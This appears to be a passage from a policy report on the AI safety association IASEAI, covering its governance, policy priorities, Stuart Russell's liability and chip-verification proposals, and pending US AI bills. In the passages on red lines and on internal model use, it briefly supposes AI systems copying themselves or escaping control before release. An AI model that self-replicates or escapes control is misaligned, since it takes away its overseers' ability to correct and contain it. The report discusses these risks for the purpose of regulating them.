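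There is still a strong case for including people who work in industry. Those who build or study AI systems inside a company are well placed to test the industry's claim that it doesn't know how to comply with limits on risk. They may also notice that a rule is easy to evade, or that it would burden small developers without making anyone safer. If IASEAI excluded them, it would lose much of this knowledge, and companies could more easily dismiss its proposals as the work of outsiders.

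Other bodies have made similar choices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reviewers from about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and IBM. The precedent is only partial, because reviewers comment on a text that someone else controls, while Council members help decide what the association will propose.

The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, goes further and includes company representatives in its governance. Its European steering committee includes Olga Nowicka, who leads OpenAI's EU policy and partnerships work. An employee in that role is paid to advance the company's position. Mitchell and Rossi are known mainly for their research on AI ethics, and Luccioni for research on AI's environmental impact, so they are better placed to disagree with their employers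 in public.

IASEAI could keep the expertise of Council members from industry and reduce the risk that conflicts of interest affect its decisions by requiring Council members to declare their interests and to abstain when a proposal would directly affect their employer. It does not appear to have published such a rule. The rule would also be useful for members from outside industry, including a working-group chair whose own organisation is developing a framework on the same subject.

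## What it asks of governments

IASEAI first set out what it wants from governments on 7 February 2025, in the ten-point call to action that closed its first conference. Accounts of the conference mention only five of the ten points, so this list is incomplete:

- recognition of how significant new developments in AI are
- prevention of institutional and social disruption driven by AI
- more public funding for research
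- cooperation between countries
- binding safety standards.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute lists the first three requests. A government can recognise the importance of AI in a speech and fund research through its next budget. Binding standards are much harder, because they need a law, a regulator and some idea of what the standards should contain. At the same conference, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University said nobody yet knew which limits to impose. She wanted governments to start by building the capacity to respond.

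Russell presented the calls to action, according to SCTY's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). In his statement, he said the world must make sure that highly capable AI "is not the last event in human history".

The call had little visible effect on the Paris summit, which began three days later. Knott, a computer scientist in Wellington, noted in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that 58 countries signed the summit's declaration and that it contained nothing concrete about AI risks or safety. Knott also asked how ideas from side events such as IASEAI's could get into the agreements that leaders sign.

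### The policy priorities for 2026

By January 2026, IASEAI had more specific aims. Its Council has chosen five policy priorities but does not appear to have adopted a detailed policy on any of them. Stellar Moments reports the aims but does not assign duties, so the second column below is an inference.

| Priority | Who would have to do what | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | Companies would tell people when they are dealing with a machine | A working group exists |
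| Privacy of conversations | AI companies would stop sharing users' conversations or training on them | No known draft standard |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Governments would limit the weapons, and IASEAI's members might refuse to work on them | The rule for members is only a possibility |
| Behavioural red lines | Regulators would set the lines, and developers would prove compliance before release | No known draft rules |
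| Protection of children | AI companies would prevent their systems from making children emotionally dependent | No known draft rules |

The right to know has two versions. Stellar Moments describes a right to know whether one is interacting with a machine or a human, while the working group that CDAC Network's director chairs is concerned with AI systems that shape decisions about people. If a bank clerk refuses a loan on an AI system's advice without mentioning the system, the bank has respected the first right, because the customer spoke to a human, but has violated the second. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to ensure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The working group's version would apply to many more organisations, including ones that have never built a chatbot.

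The privacy priority could conflict with other safety measures. An AI company that wants to catch someone planning a bioweapon has to examine some conversations and may need to pass them to the police. A standard that forbade all sharing would rule out such reports, so IASEAI would need to write exceptions and decide who may use them.

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Just before the first conference, Russell told AFP (*AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'*) that AI must come with "cast-iron guarantees" against mass harm, especially as its use in weapons becomes more likely. He also criticised Google for being willing to override its employees' views.

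That complaint helps explain why IASEAI is considering a binding principle for its members as well as limits on governments. The model is the American Medical Association's rule against doctors taking part in executions. The rule has not ended executions in the United States, but doctors who refuse can appeal to the standards of their profession. An engineer who refuses to work on weapons has only a personal objection, which an employer can more easily dismiss.

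Emotional dependency in children is difficult to regulate because there is no agreed way to tell when fondness for a chatbot becomes dependency. Lawmakers could instead forbid particular designs, such as a chatbot that acts hurt when a child wants to stop talking. Companies would still have to know which users are children, and checking everyone's age means collecting more personal information, which is in tension with the privacy priority.

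### Routes to influence

IASEAI publishes its policy analysis in position papers on subjects including regulation, technical standards and research funding, though officials are not obliged to read them. In January 2026 the association was also seeking liaison status with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and accreditation with the United Nations and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body.

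An organisation with liaison status can send experts to ISO committees and comment on drafts, but only national standards bodies can vote. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. They could still matter a great deal for red lines, because a law might ban AI systems from copying themselves and leave a standard to specify how developers must test for this.

UN accreditation would also let IASEAI present its views without giving it a vote. Nonprofits usually seek consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which lets them attend meetings and submit statements. Applicants must have existed for at least two years, so IASEAI could not have qualified before November 2026. IASEAI already works with UNESCO, which co-hosted its second conference, according to The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026).

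In a New Delhi session that Digital Watch summarised, Russell argued for working through international bodies because a few countries develop most AI but its harms cross borders. A country with no large AI company can do little about a model's design by regulating its own industry, but it can vote on a standard or help negotiate a treaty.

### What Russell advocates himself

Russell also supports measures that the association has not adopted, sometimes using his IASEAI title. In March 2026 he signed *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) as the association's president. The declaration, from The Elders, a group of former world leaders, calls for urgent action on military AI, human rights and the environmental damage from data centres. The environment is not among IASEAI's five policy priorities, so his signature is not a reliable guide to the association's policy.

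His main personal proposal is strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm its product causes even if the company was not careless. He told members in January 2026 that software companies have long escaped responsibility through user agreements, citing a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5.

Russell expects strict liability to improve safety through insurance. A developer that might owe large damages would want to insure itself. The insurer would demand safety procedures before covering it, and the developer would have to build them into its products. His precedent is domestic electricity, which often caused fires and electrocutions in its early days. Insurers jointly created Underwriters Laboratories to certify products, and he thinks electricity would have spread much more slowly without it.

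Stellar Moments considers liability more achievable than regulation, because it changes companies' incentives without requiring regulators to understand the technology in depth. This helps with harms that happen often. Insurers could learn from thousands of electrical fires, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to use in setting prices. Liability also stops deterring a company once the damages exceed what it can pay, since a company worth $1 trillion goes bankrupt whether it causes $1 trillion of damage or $100 trillion. Requiring approval before release, which Russell supports, would therefore fill a gap that liability leaves.

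Russell's other proposal is to build safety checks into computer chips. Anyone can copy dangerous software for free and publish it anonymously, so governments can't easily police it. Advanced chips take hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers to make, so the supply chain is hard to avoid. A developer would attach a proof of safety to a program, and the chip would check the proof and refuse to run the program if the proof was missing or wrong. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the chip would not have to repeat the developer's work.

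Russell compares this to the certificates that web browsers check before trusting a site. But a certificate shows who controls a site, which is much easier than showing that a program is safe. He also says no central authority would be necessary. That is true of approving individual programs, since any chip could check a proof by itself. But somebody would still have to decide which properties the chips require, and would have enormous power over what software people could run.

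The experts he consulted, including hardware architects and cybersecurity specialists, were "reasonably optimistic". But the scheme depends on proofs that nobody can yet produce for large language models, and it would not affect the chips people already own.

### Objections and the reply from aviation

After complaining that the first conference had mostly gathered people who were already convinced, the Center for AI Policy urged supporters of regulation to debate those who object on grounds of economic competition, national security or opposition to government oversight. It suggested a possible compromise, with strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI and few for the rest. This would fit well with Russell's idea of a different limit for each kind of harm.

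Other critics think the association's most serious concerns are misplaced. A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the Paris summit for largely ignoring "far-fetched risks", and regretted only that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration and confirm this change in focus. If the commentary is right, the case for a strict limit on extinction risk fails, but the arguments for the right to know and for protecting children are unaffected.

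The most common objection is that strict rules slow innovation. *AI's Fast-Forward Button* (Lusinchi, 2025) quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball on an estimate that European-style compliance adds 5–17% to the cost of any corporate use of AI. Ball also says that businesses do not know how to comply and that policymakers cannot objectively describe what compliance would look like. The same complaint applies to IASEAI's demand for proof. Meeting that demand could also cost far more than 17%, because a developer that cannot produce the proof cannot release its product.

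Russell replies that "you cannot have innovation without safety", and his main example is the Boeing 737 Max. He told members that Boeing had bypassed airworthiness certification to get the aircraft to market quickly. Two crashes killed 346 people, the total cost reached about $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation to Airbus. He concluded that deregulation had damaged the industry in this case.

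The example is good evidence that weak oversight can cost an industry more than strict oversight would have. It is a weaker argument for certification, because the American regulator did certify the 737 Max, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. A requirement for approval before release would protect people only if the inspectors were independent and understood what they were inspecting. The example also raises a problem for Russell's views on liability, since Boeing knew it could be sued over a crash and sold the aircraft anyway.

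Some opponents of regulation say it would let China take the lead in AI. Russell calls this argument "misplaced" because China may have the strictest AI regulation in the world. His reply answers the claim that China has no rules, but many of those rules control what AI systems may output, and a country can censor chatbots heavily without slowing the development of more capable ones.

Russell used aviation again in September 2026, this time against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, who agrees that AI is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He compared his proposal to the safety car in Formula 1, which slows the drivers in dangerous conditions without stopping the race. He also wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies and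 common standards for the leading companies in democratic countries.

Russell replied in the *Guardian* that a new aircraft enters service only after it has passed every test and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the exchange, he compared the alternative to Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. But he acknowledged that a closer reading of Amodei's letter showed some agreement between them.

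Russell is right that a slower schedule doesn't make a system safe. If researchers need five years to solve a problem and a slowdown gives them two, the company still releases an unsafe system. But Amodei's proposal also covers a company's internal use of AI models before release, which the comparison with aircraft leaves out. An untested aircraft is harmless in the hangar, but an unreleased model that a company uses internally might already escape control. A rule requiring approval before release would have to count this internal use as a release, or the approval would come too late.

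### The law in late 2026

Lawmakers have taken up several of these ideas, although there is no evidence that IASEAI influenced them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest aim |
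|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | IASEAI's priority of proof before deployment |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Make developers liable for unintended actions of their models that affect third parties | Russell's personal proposal on liability |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluate models, without binding federal safety standards | Falls short of the binding standards in the call to action |

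The MONITOR Act comes closest to what IASEAI wants, but it would require approval rather than proof. A regulator could approve a model because it had passed a set of tests, but for the most serious harms, no practical amount of testing could show that a model meets Russell's limits. The SAFE AI Act also has much in common with Amodei's proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

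Since none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, supporters of strict rules could also turn to the states. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens if Congress does not act. State laws could fairly easily cover the right to know or the protection of children, but they would be a poor way to limit autonomous weapons because the federal government controls the armed forces.

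Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin drafting international rules on those weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. IASEAI could adopt its principle for members without waiting for governments, but it does not appear to have done so.
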